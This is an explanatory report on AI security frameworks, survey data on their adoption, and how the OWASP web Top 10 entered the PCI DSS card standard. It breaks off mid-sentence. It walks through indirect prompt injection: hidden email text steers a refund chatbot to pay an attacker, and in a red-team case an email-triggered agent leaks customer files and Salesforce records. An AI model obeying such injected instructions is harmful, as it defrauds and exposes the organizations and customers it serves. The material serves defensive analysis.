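# AI security frameworks: who uses them, how they are mapped to one another, and whether they improve security

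## What AI security frameworks are and what adopting one means

An AI security framework is a published document or database that organizations use as a guide to protecting AI systems from attack. The term covers short lists of common weaknesses, catalogues of attackers' methods, management processes, catalogues of safeguards, standards against which an outside body can certify a company and, by extension, laws. Security teams use frameworks to decide what to fix, vendors cite them to customers, and buyers and regulators ask about them. This use does not by itself show that frameworks make systems harder to attack. "Following" a framework can mean anything from mentioning it on a website to paying outsiders to attack the product.

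An online shop might have a chatbot, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads customers' email, looks up their orders and issues refunds through the shop's payment system. Someone posing as a customer could send an email containing white text on a white background that instructs the model to refund $400 to a card the sender chose. The model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one stretch of text, so it may follow the sender's instruction instead of the shop's. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the instructions arrive in material that the system reads as part of its work. The harm depends on what the system can do. The refund chatbot is an agent, a system that acts through other software. Microsoft (2026) points out that an injection into an agent can trigger an action, while an injection into a tool that only summarizes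 text can bias the summary.

### The refund chatbot under six kinds of framework

The shortest kind of framework is the risk list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of weaknesses in web applications, also ranks those of LLM applications, and OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The other seven are tampered components from suppliers, poisoned training data and models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, the exposure of hidden instructions and other context, flaws in the search technology that fetches documents for a model, and careless handling of the model's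 output. In the shop's case, the attacker gets in through prompt injection, and the intrusion costs the shop money because of excessive agency.

The previous edition's entry on the subject, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, describes a case similar to the shop's. A developer gives an assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarize messages, but the chosen plugin can also send them, and a malicious email causes the assistant to forward private information to the attacker. OWASP recommends a plugin that can only read, a login with read-only rights, and a person who reviews each draft and presses "send". The shop's equivalents would be a refund tool that returns money only to the card that paid, a payment login that permits nothing else, and an employee who approves refunds above some sum. OWASP also advises developers to put the authorization check in the downstream system instead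 of leaving it to the model. The shop's payment system would then check that the order exists and has not already been refunded.

ATLAS, a knowledge base from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, can be used to describe the same event from the attacker's side. It lists attackers' goals ("tactics") and methods ("techniques"), which MITRE compiles from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. The shop's case matches three entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026): indirect prompt injection brings in the instructions, "AI agent tool invocation" issues the refund, and financial harm is the result. MITRE rates the maturity of each entry. Financial harm is "realized", meaning that real attackers have done it, but the first two are only "demonstrated", meaning that researchers have shown them on realistic systems.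 As one countermeasure, MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the model's context. Every customer email is untrusted data, so a strict reading would leave the shop's chatbot unable to refund anything without a person's confirmation.

One of MITRE's case studies closely resembles the shop's situation. Researchers searched a company's website for support addresses that an AI agent might be answering, then sent an email telling any such agent to write to an address of theirs. They inferred from the reply that an agent was there, that incoming mail activated it and that it could send mail. Further prompts revealed a file of customer account owners and a tool for reading records from Salesforce, a customer database. A final prompt got the agent to email out the contents of the file and the Salesforce records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability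 to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that the security firm Zenity ran this attack on its own replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Microsoft's tools. The case is therefore good evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary process. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, the shop would decide who answers for the chatbot and how to handle risks from the company that supplies the model. Under Map, it would write down what the chatbot is for, how much loss it will tolerate, and how likely and how large each harm might be. Measure covers testing before launch and during operation, involving independent assessors or staff who did not build the system. Manage, according to arc42's *NIST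 AI RMF* summary, means prioritizing risks, responding to them and recovering. Only one of the Measure outcomes deals with security by name. It calls for the organization to evaluate and document security and resilience, but sets no test or passing mark. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and a shop could work carefully through all four functions and still need to learn about refund caps elsewhere. A revision of the 2023 text is in progress.

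A control catalogue supplies that kind of detail. It is a structured set of controls, which are specific safeguards that someone can put in place and check. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is one such catalogue for AI. For the refund chatbot, a typical control would be that the agent holds only the permissions its task requires. An assessor can look at the payment login and mark the control as met or unmet.

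ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies to the company rather than the chatbot. Red Hat, a software firm, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems, comparable to ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security, with an emphasis on ethics, risk management, transparency and accountability. An accredited outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification means that the shop has policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI systems, including the chatbot, but it does not guarantee that a particular malicious email will fail.

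The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, so a shop's refund chatbot would probably fall outside that class. The duty more likely to apply is to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, which does nothing about the white text. Different kinds of framework also influence one another. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate 384-page guide, its contributors' work shaped the draft security standard for the Act.

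### Four depths of adoption

Someone who reports that the shop "uses" the OWASP list could mean any of four things, each deeper than the last. The first is that the shop names the list in a policy or a sales brochure. The second is mapping, where an employee draws up a table that matches the shop's risks or safeguards to OWASP's entries, with the refund tool next to excessive agency. OWASP supplies material for such tables. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes an appendix in the new edition that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the NIST framework and the AI Controls Matrix. Neither naming nor mapping changes the chatbot. The third is implementation, where an engineer restricts what the payment login can do and caps the refund. The fourth is that outsiders test the result, for instance by sending the chatbot several hundred malicious emails and recording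 the attack success rate, the share that achieve their goal.

Publishers' popularity figures measure interest and do not show adoption at even the first depth. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new list within 48 hours and over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Certification is harder to place. The auditor is an outsider, but reading the shop's procedures and interviewing its staff tests the management system and not the refund cap, unless the audit also covers the cap itself.

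Companies also don't have to pass through the depths of adoption in order. An engineer may cap refunds out of common sense, without having heard of OWASP, and the company would still appear as a non-adopter in a survey of framework use.

### From a published list to fewer incidents

A framework reduces harm only if every step in a sequence succeeds. The framework must cover the right risks, the organization must choose and install controls that address them, and those controls must work against real attackers so that incidents fall.

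The 2026 OWASP edition provides some evidence on whether the lists name the right risks, because its compilers checked their vote against a record of incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that they gathered 7,714 records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The vote and the incidents were consistent on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners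 overrated the risk. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the incident record.

A framework can also leave out a risk. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing frameworks each cover "only slices" of the field. Their comparison calls for some caution because it gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" in every row. It also gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added several safeguards for agents and their tools in October 2025.

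The second link, choosing controls, can fail even when the list is right. OWASP's entry on excessive agency includes logging and rate limits, which are easy to add and don't disrupt anyone's work, but OWASP warns that they only limit the damage. An organization that adopted only those two could truthfully report that it had acted on the entry. Requiring human approval offers more protection but takes more effort, and MITRE acknowledges that the overhead of extra approvals may conflict with the security benefit.

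Installation fails in more ordinary ways. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that developers try out, replace with a better one, and leave available to the agent. The shop's policy might require approval for large refunds while the agent can still issue them through the old refund tool, which has no approval step.

Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that because instructions and data share one channel, every mitigation for prompt injection makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Suppose the shop's filter misses one malicious email in a hundred, and that attempts succeed independently. An attacker who sends 500 emails has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of getting at least one refund, and can expect about five. If the payment system caps automatic refunds at $40, the expected loss is about $200. Without a cap, the loss depends on how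 much the attacker requests. This is why OWASP now tells developers to assume that someone will manipulate the model and to limit what can happen next. Human approval can also be attacked. MITRE lists an attack that floods an agent with minor actions requiring review, so that the reviewers waste their time. It labels this attack "feasible", its lowest maturity level.

Even when controls work, it is hard to observe whether they improve security. Attackers may move on to another weakness or another company. A company that starts logging properly may also record more incidents than before because it now notices them.

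People disagree about how often this chain holds. The favorable view is that shared lists spread knowledge that few organizations could assemble alone. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and a dozen others with contributions to ATLAS, which MITRE now updates every month. A small organization can use, for free, what those companies have learned. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security firm Evoke, recalls that OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he began working on securing agents. His company sponsors the project, so he is not neutral, but his account is plausible for a field this young. Shared lists also give buyers leverage. A company that buys its chatbot can ask competing vendors what they do about excessive agency, even if none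 of its employees could have come up with the question.

The opposing view is that frameworks reward paperwork. A buyer can see a mapping table but usually cannot see the permissions on a refund tool, so a vendor gets much the same credit for the table as for the engineering, at a fraction of the cost. NIST's framework makes this easier because so many of its outcomes call for documentation. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, raised a related concern with ReversingLabs. He accepts OWASP's advice to contain the damage but expects the industry to respond with more gates and approval steps. He thinks these cannot secure an agent that behaves differently on every run, because nobody can approve behavior that does not yet exist. He would rather work on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told the same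 outlet, in effect replying to Maccherone, that permissions can stay fixed even when the model's behavior varies. Hayes seems to be right about the refund cap, since the payment system can enforce a $40 limit without anyone predicting what the model will do. Maccherone's objection is stronger against controls that depend on judging the model's conduct case by case.

Both views can be true of different adopters, and the balance depends on how many organizations get past mapping and what testers find when they do. Comparing the incident records of adopters and non-adopters is open to a selection effect, in which an observer can mistake a difference that existed before adoption for a result of it. For example, a company that follows the OWASP list may already have had a careful security team, and would then have had fewer incidents even without the list.

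## What surveys say about who uses which framework

Figures on how many organizations use AI security frameworks come mainly from surveys in which executives and security staff describe their own employers. About a dozen of these surveys appeared in 2025 and 2026, and companies that sell security products paid for many of them. In general, most respondents say their organization has a framework or a policy, but only a minority report having the safeguards that such documents recommend. The exact percentages are much less reliable than this general pattern because they vary widely depending on who answers and how the question is worded.

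### Named frameworks

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 61% of organizations "are aligning" to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the highest survey figure for any single AI security framework. IANS, which advises corporate security teams, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs), so the 61% is about 69 people.

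A larger survey produced a figure about half as high. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026, through employees who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment or had expertise in them. It asked which rules and standards influence their organization's decisions about responsible AI, and respondents could choose several. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results: 60% chose the EU's data protection law, 43% the EU AI Act, 36% ISO/IEC 42001, 33% the NIST framework and 16% the OECD's AI principles, while 12% reported no influence. McKinsey offered the ISO and NIST options for the first time, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with, and the survey had no respondents in China. The three-point gap between ISO and NIST is probably too small to rank one above the other.

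Organizations that align to a framework have presumably been influenced by it, so McKinsey's figure for influence (33%) should be higher than IANS's figure for alignment (61%). The two surveys must have reached different kinds of organization, or respondents must have understood the questions differently. Geography may be part of the reason, since McKinsey also polled companies in Europe, Asia and Latin America, where an American agency's framework may have less influence. McKinsey also asked about responsible AI in general, which covers fairness and privacy as well as security.

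The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the AI Controls Matrix, surveyed 1,025 IT and security professionals in 2025. The security vendor Tenable (2025) commissioned the survey. According to THE Journal's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025), more than half of the organizations rely on compliance frameworks "like the NIST AI RMF or the EU AI Act". Because the NIST framework is voluntary and the EU AI Act is binding law, this result doesn't show how many organizations chose a framework freely.

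Surveys almost never give figures for OWASP or ATLAS by name. One exception is a reader poll on the page of Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, where 50% of votes went to the NIST framework, 20% to the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, and 10% each to Google's framework, OWASP's guide and MITRE ATLAS. Those percentages could come from as few as ten people. The main poll on the page had 169 participants, but it was about which OWASP risks worried them most, and someone can worry about prompt injection without using the list. Data may be scarce because the people surveyed are executives. Developers and testers are the people most likely to work with OWASP's list or look up an ATLAS technique, and a CISO may not know whether they do.

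The published results also do not break down the use of named frameworks by sector or company size. The nearest substitute is McKinsey's score for the maturity of responsible-AI practices, which runs from 1 to 4 and averages 2.3. Technology, media and telecommunications companies and financial firms score highest, and Stanford HAI gives regional averages of 2.5 for Asia-Pacific, 2.3 for Europe and 2.2 for both North and Latin America. Budgets differ far more than scores. Most organizations with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that about one in five large enterprises rated themselves well prepared, and over 40% of mid-sized firms rated themselves underprepared. Lakera, which sells AI security software,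 had only 183 valid responses, so each size group was small. Large companies probably use frameworks more often, given their budgets and compliance staff, but these surveys did not measure it.

### Policies and programs

More respondents report having an AI policy than using any one framework, though the share with a policy depends heavily on what counts as one. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, asks about AI policies in its annual AI Pulse Poll. Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 for a report by the vendor Check Point, and TechInformed published the main results. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, sponsored by the vendor Backslash Security.

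| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, from McKinsey's survey | Some responsible-AI policy | 89% |
| IANS | A dedicated, stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| TechInformed, on Check Point's survey | Documented AI security policies | 45% |
| ISACA | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Bromiley, practitioners only | A formal AI risk management and compliance program | 36% |
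| TechInformed, on Check Point's survey | AI security policies that the organization actively enforces and audits | 14% |

The shares are generally lower where the wording is more demanding. If the online shop with the refund chatbot had one page of rules forbidding employees to paste customer data into ChatGPT, it would count toward the 89% and could reasonably count itself in the 66%, even though those rules don't affect what the chatbot can refund.

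The surveys also show different rates of change. ISACA's figure rose from 28% in 2025 to 38%, and the share of McKinsey's respondents without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. But the share of SANS's practitioners with a formal program rose only from 35% to 36%. Organizations may write policies faster than they build programs, which would fit all three results.

The largest reported rise is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, where the share of organizations that assess the security of AI tools went from 37% to 64% in a year. The World Economic Forum asked whether the organization has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The 64% consists of 40% of organizations that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess a tool once. Between August 25 and October 1, 2025, 804 qualified participants in 92 countries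 responded, including 316 CISOs and 105 chief executives. A rise of 27 points is too large for chance, but some of it could come from a change in who answered. The question also doesn't mention a framework or set a standard for the process, so an organization that only emails a questionnaire to the vendor could answer yes.

Executives may also overrate their own organizations. SANS asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders whether they had a formal program, and 50% said they did, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls the 14-point gap a real difference in perception because the wording was identical. That is possible, but the two groups did not necessarily work for the same employers, and the leaders may simply come from organizations that more often have programs. The leaders' group is also so small that, even if both groups were random samples, the margin of error on the difference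 would be almost 14 points. Bromiley adds that some leaders claim both a formal program and an early-stage one, because 44% chose the early-stage option. But 50% and 44% add up to less than 100%, so the two answers need not overlap.

The security vendor Heimdal found a similar split among 1,000 IT professionals, according to a press release on TechRound. In the United States, 29% of top executives and vice presidents said AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. In Britain the figures were 18% and 11%. Agreement between the two surveys makes it more likely that executives are too optimistic, and most of the figures on framework use come from executives.

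### Reported safeguards and testing

In the most useful surveys, the same people answered questions about both frameworks and safeguards. Of the 113 CISOs IANS surveyed, 31% reported logging and monitoring prompts, 19% had defenses against prompt injection, 16% used red teaming or other adversarial testing designed for AI, and 15% filtered their models' output. About 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it was not currently a priority.

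At least 32% of organizations said they were aligning to the NIST framework but had never attacked their own AI systems, assuming that everyone answered both questions. The 39% that were not aligning can make up at most 39 points of the 71% that were untested, so the remaining 32 points must come from the 61% that were aligning. That is at least 52% of the aligners (32 ÷ 61). The true share could be much higher, and IANS could calculate it exactly from the individual answers.

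In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, more than half of the organizations relied on compliance frameworks, but THE Journal reports that only 26% did security testing specific to AI, 22% classified and encrypted their AI data, and 15% had security practices for building and running models. By the same reasoning, at least 24% of the sample relied on a framework without doing AI-specific testing, which is nearly half of those who relied on one. Neither survey proves that frameworks are useless, since an organization might adopt one first and start testing a year later, but both show that a claim of alignment with a framework can't be treated as evidence of testing.

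Check Point's respondents reported similarly low levels of protection. Only 17% had broadly deployed runtime controls, which are safeguards that work while the system is in use, such as checking inputs, filtering outputs and authorizing each use of a tool. More than half (56%) had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc.

Cybersecurity Insiders asked 1,253 security professionals how their organizations primarily enforce AI security policies. The results appear in its *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the vendor Netskope distributes. The most common answer, at 31%, was written rules that depend on employees' compliance. Another 23% block violations in real time, 20% scan for them afterwards, 15% use controls on employees' devices, and 11% have no AI security policy or do not enforce one.

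In ISACA's survey, only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident. For the shop, having such a process would mean knowing who can switch off the refund chatbot at 3 a.m. and having tested the shutdown.

A shortage of skills probably explains part of the lag. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2024) surveyed more than 1,300 tech professionals, and 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly around new weaknesses such as prompt injection. A year later, 39% of Lakera's respondents named a lack of talent as a challenge, the most common answer. Policies may come first because writing them doesn't require these skills.

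Low figures for AI-specific safeguards can still understate how well an organization protects itself. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu, another security specialist. Respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. For example, a security team would restrict the refund chatbot's payment login through ordinary access control, which would not appear under any of IANS's headings for prompts, red teaming and filters.

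However, there is little sign that ordinary access control covers most AI agents. Zeltser and Yu found that the assets least likely to have dedicated controls included the credentials agents use, the data flowing through agents, and the software connecting agents to tools. Respondents most often named the credentials and the data as their greatest worries. Only 14% of the CISOs IANS surveyed included non-human identities, such as the accounts agents use, in their regular reviews of who has access to what.

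### The limits of the figures

The 44-point difference between IANS's 61% and Check Point's 17% does not measure the share of organizations that align to the NIST framework but lack runtime controls, because the two percentages describe different people. If only 15% of Check Point's respondents aligned to the framework and all of them had runtime controls, both published figures would still be correct, yet nobody in Check Point's sample would align to the framework and lack the controls. The calculation for IANS's CISOs worked because the same 113 people gave both answers.

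Differences in wording and recruitment can easily affect survey results more than real differences between respondents do. The API security vendor Pynt reports in its *GenAI Application Security Report*, based on 250 responses, that 54% have "fully deployed" security for LLMs. That is more than three times the share of Check Point's respondents with broadly deployed runtime controls, even though "fully" sounds more demanding than "broadly".

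Reported incident rates vary even more. Check Point found that 54% of organizations had confirmed an AI-related security incident, while the Cloud Security Alliance found that 34% of those with AI workloads had suffered a breach. Lakera found that 15% had had an incident in the past year, and McKinsey found that 8% had. Check Point's total includes employees' unauthorized use of AI and phishing messages written with AI, whereas the definition Stanford HAI cites when presenting McKinsey's data requires actual harm.

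For a result near 50%, a random sample of 300 organizations has a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.057). A random sample of 113, the number of CISOs in IANS's survey, would have a margin of about 9 points, so a finding of 61% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 52% to 70%.

But the formula accounts only for random sampling error, and most of these surveys did not choose respondents at random. Zeltser and Yu's survey was open to anyone whose job includes securing AI, according to the announcement on eNewsPF. Lakera recruited from its own network, industry mailing lists and players of Gandalf, its game about tricking a chatbot. It says its sample is not representative and may lean toward people who already care about security. The practitioners SANS surveyed all worked for organizations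 that were using AI or planning to.

Self-selection can change a result far more than sampling error does. Suppose that 35% of all companies align to the NIST framework and that their CISOs are three times as likely as other CISOs to answer a survey on AI governance. The aligners would then make up 62% of respondents (0.35 × 3 ÷ (0.35 × 3 + 0.65)), close to IANS's figure of 61%. Collecting 30,000 answers instead of 300 would shrink the margin of error to about 0.6 points, but the survey would still find about 62%. The true share could equally be above 61%, if CISOs with weak programs were more likely to respond because they wanted to compare themselves with others.

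The word "aligning" is also ambiguous, and a larger sample would not fix that. A CISO could truthfully answer yes after asking an employee to read the NIST framework, or after testing every AI system under its Measure function. The 61% could therefore include organizations at all four depths of adoption, as well as some that only intend to start.

Headline findings are sometimes worded differently from the questionnaire. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that only 7% of organizations enforce AI governance in real time and subtracts this from the 73% that deploy AI tools to get a "66-point structural deficit". Those 7% chose the answer "We have proactive governance", which does not mention real-time enforcement. In the same survey, 23% said they mainly enforce their policies by blocking violations in real time. Vendors have an interest in reporting large gaps because they sell products to close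 them. Zeltser and Yu have a milder interest because their report promotes their own matrix for planning AI defenses.

Some surveys link governance to better practice. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) announced the results of a study with Google. According to Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), organizations with formal governance were three times as likely to train staff on AI security tools and twice as likely to adopt AI agents. A well-funded security department could produce both the governance and the training, which is the selection effect again. Greater use of agents also increases exposure to attack.

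McKinsey found an average maturity score of 2.6 where an AI governance role or an audit and ethics team was responsible, and 1.8 where nobody was clearly responsible. But governance is one of the five dimensions in the score, so some of that difference probably comes from how the score is calculated. Zeltser and Yu's comparison is more informative because it involves safeguards. Respondents whose organizations had not settled who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The group was small, and Zeltser concludes only that many of these organizations have not yet made a deliberate decision.

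### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would draw a random sample from a business register, include enough companies of each size and sector to compare them, and publish the response rate. It would ask about one system at a time, because a bank may test its customer chatbot thoroughly and its internal search tool not at all. For each framework, including OWASP's list, ATLAS and ISO/IEC 42001, it would ask separately whether the company had named it, mapped it, implemented it or had outside testing done. The list should also include an invented framework. If 10% of respondents claimed to use it, readers would know roughly how much to discount the other answers.

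Questions about safeguards should have answers that someone could check. A surveyor could ask what the chatbot's payment login permits, how large a refund the chatbot can issue without approval, when an outsider last attacked it, and how many attempts succeeded, rather than whether the shop has "implemented agent security". It would help to ask whether each safeguard predates the organization's adoption of the framework, since only later ones could result from it. The surveyor should put the same questions to an executive and an engineer at the same company, which would settle whether the gap in SANS's results is a difference in perception. Inspecting the systems of a random subset of respondents would show how often the answers are true.

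If 20% of non-adopters and 30% of adopters had a particular safeguard, a survey would need about 290 organizations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following the same organizations for several years would show whether safeguards appear after adoption. Many companies would refuse to describe their weaknesses in such detail, especially to a vendor that hopes to sell them something. A government statistics office that can guarantee confidentiality would have a better chance of getting answers.

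## How the OWASP web Top 10 entered the payment card security standard

Most of the organizations in these surveys could choose whether to follow an AI security framework, but businesses that take card payments had to follow an older OWASP list, the Top 10 for web applications. OWASP published that list in 2003 to raise awareness, and within two years the card industry had copied the ten entries into a standard that merchants must meet by contract. There are now more than twenty years of evidence about what happens when a risk list becomes compulsory.

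### The first list and the first card standard

Creativyst's *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (2003) reproduces the press release that launched the list on January 13, 2003. OWASP wanted government and industry to concentrate on the worst flaws, which, according to InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities*, were common and easy to exploit with readily available tools. Command injection is sixth in the copy that Frank (2003), in *UOTD*, sent to fellow web developers. In an injection attack, someone enters text on a web page and a system behind the page runs it as a command. For example, if an online shop passes whatever visitors type in its search box straight to its database, a visitor can type a database command and read other customers' orders. Programmers call this variant SQL injection, after the language most databases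 use.

OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) changed a few entries and urged all companies to adopt the list, which it called an "awareness document". The first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) came out on December 15, 2004. Requirement 6.5 of Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) told companies to base web software on secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's and referred them to the Top 10 by name. It also required developers to prevent ten listed vulnerabilities, which match OWASP's 2004 entries one for one and in the same order.

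The OWASP contributor van der Stock (2005) wrote in *PCI* that he had seen a draft of the payment card security standard while discussing card handling with Visa, but learned of the final version from a post to an OWASP mailing list. He was delighted that it named the Top 10, and he planned to edit OWASP's longer development guide to agree with it.

### Who enforces the standard

The card brands Visa, MasterCard, Discover, American Express and JCB back PCI DSS (Retail Customer Experience, 2008). In 2006 they set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard and approves assessors but leaves penalties to the brands.

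A typical shop accepts cards through a contract with an acquiring bank, not with Visa. The bank collects the money from customers' banks and pays it to the shop. It belongs to the card networks, whose rules require it to make its merchants comply with PCI DSS, so it includes that requirement in its contract with the shop.

The shop then has to show regularly that it complies. A small merchant usually fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. A very large one typically hires an approved assessor, who examines documents and systems, interviews staff and writes a report. If a merchant doesn't comply, or loses card data, the card brand can fine the acquiring bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant under their contract. The bank can also stop processing the merchant's card payments, which would put most online shops out of business. None of this requires a court or a regulator,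 though some US states also recognize PCI DSS in their laws.

OWASP lists two US government bodies among the early adopters of the Top 10. The Federal Trade Commission recommended it to all companies, and the Defense Information Systems Agency named it a best practice. Neither recommendation mattered as much to an ordinary shop as a bank that could cut off its income. But one weakness of the payment card standard is that merchants choose and pay their own assessors.

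### How the wording loosened

For a time, OWASP's volunteers could change merchants' duties by revising their list. In *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10*, Coates (2009) quotes a note in version 1.2.1 of the standard that required companies to use the current OWASP guide whenever OWASP updated it. He concludes that the next Top 10 would bind merchants as soon as OWASP officially released it. A merchant that had changed nothing could then have fallen out of compliance, even if the card industry had not reviewed the new entries.

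The PCI Security Standards Council reduced the standard's reliance on OWASP long before version 4. Version 2.0, *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010), requires companies to follow current best practices and gives OWASP's guide as one example, along with publications from SANS and CERT.

The latest wording is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, which SAP (2026) was still using for an assessment signed in March 2026. Under Requirement 6.2.4, developers must prevent or mitigate six classes of attack: injection, attacks on data and data structures, attacks on cryptography, attacks on business logic, attacks on access control, and attacks through any vulnerability that the company has rated high-risk. The requirement does not mention OWASP. The guidance beside other requirements refers to OWASP's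 code review guide, risk rating method and penetration testing programs, none of which is the Top 10. SC Media seems to confuse the list with its publisher when it writes that version 4.0 of the standard cites the Top 10 several times as a reference model.

An assessor checks requirement 6.2.4 by reading procedures and interviewing developers, so a company could meet it without anyone attacking its software. The Council separately requires a qualified tester, independent of the team responsible, to try to break in at least once a year. The tester must look for the vulnerabilities in 6.2.4 at a minimum, and the company must fix what the tester finds and have it tested again. This is close to the deepest level of adoption, testing by outsiders, but the tester may be an employee.

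### Scanners, firewalls and training

Once merchants had to prove that they had dealt with OWASP's entries, vendors began selling tools to help them do so. Tenable added checks for the risks OWASP had identified to its Nessus scanner, and described the checks in a paper on demonstrating compliance. Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement* includes a table of the items under requirement 6.5, showing which of them the company's code scanner checks in each programming language.

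The training requirements followed the same pattern. Version 2.0 required assessors to interview a sample of developers and obtain evidence that they knew secure coding techniques. Version 3.2.1, from 2018, required training every year, and version 4.0.1 still does. Required training is probably the strongest argument for having made the list compulsory, because many developers would otherwise have had no reason to study SQL injection.

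Companies also argued over what the rules required. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* describes the original guidance as easy to understand, since people read it as an instruction to test for the OWASP Top 10. Requirement 6.6 then gave companies a choice between reviewing their web applications and installing a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches the application. Companies asked whether a review meant reading the code or attacking the running program, and whether an ordinary network firewall with some extra features would qualify. In response, the PCI Security Standards Council issued a supplement, *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). The choice ended on March 31, 2025, and every public-facing web application covered by the standard now needs an automated tool that detects and prevents attacks.

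In 2005, a volunteer proposed an OWASP project to write security standards for card-processing sites. In *New OWASP project*, lyal (2005) replied that several of the proposed sections duplicated what PCI already required. He thought tests for flaws such as SQL injection would be more useful.

### OWASP's warning

OWASP now tells companies that insist on using the Top 10 as a coding or testing standard that it is "the bare minimum and just a starting point". The list describes risks, many of which are hard to test. Most forms of testing cannot assess "insecure design", an entry in the 2021 edition. A scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but finding out whether the logging would expose a real attack takes interviews and records of past incidents. OWASP therefore rejects as "simply untrue" any vendor's claim that a tool covers the whole Top 10.

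The entries have also become broader. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), half of them now cover more than 30 types of software weakness each. NVISO, which sells penetration tests, advises against ordering one "according to the Top 10". Two testers could both follow such an order and look for quite different things.

OWASP's alternative to the Top 10 is its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a set of requirements that a tester can verify. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes version 5.0, which has three levels. The basic level contains about 20% of the requirements, and the next adds about 50%. Each requirement has a number that includes the edition, such as v5.0.0-6.2.1, so a contract can cite an exact requirement whose meaning won't change when OWASP publishes a new edition. The payment card industry had already tied its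 standard to the Top 10, which is shorter and vaguer than the ASVS.

### How many companies stay compliant

The telecommunications company Verizon also assesses merchants, and it has published compliance figures since 2010. Several months before the annual assessment is due, its assessors can run an interim check, which catches companies that have let safeguards lapse since their last pass. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives these results:

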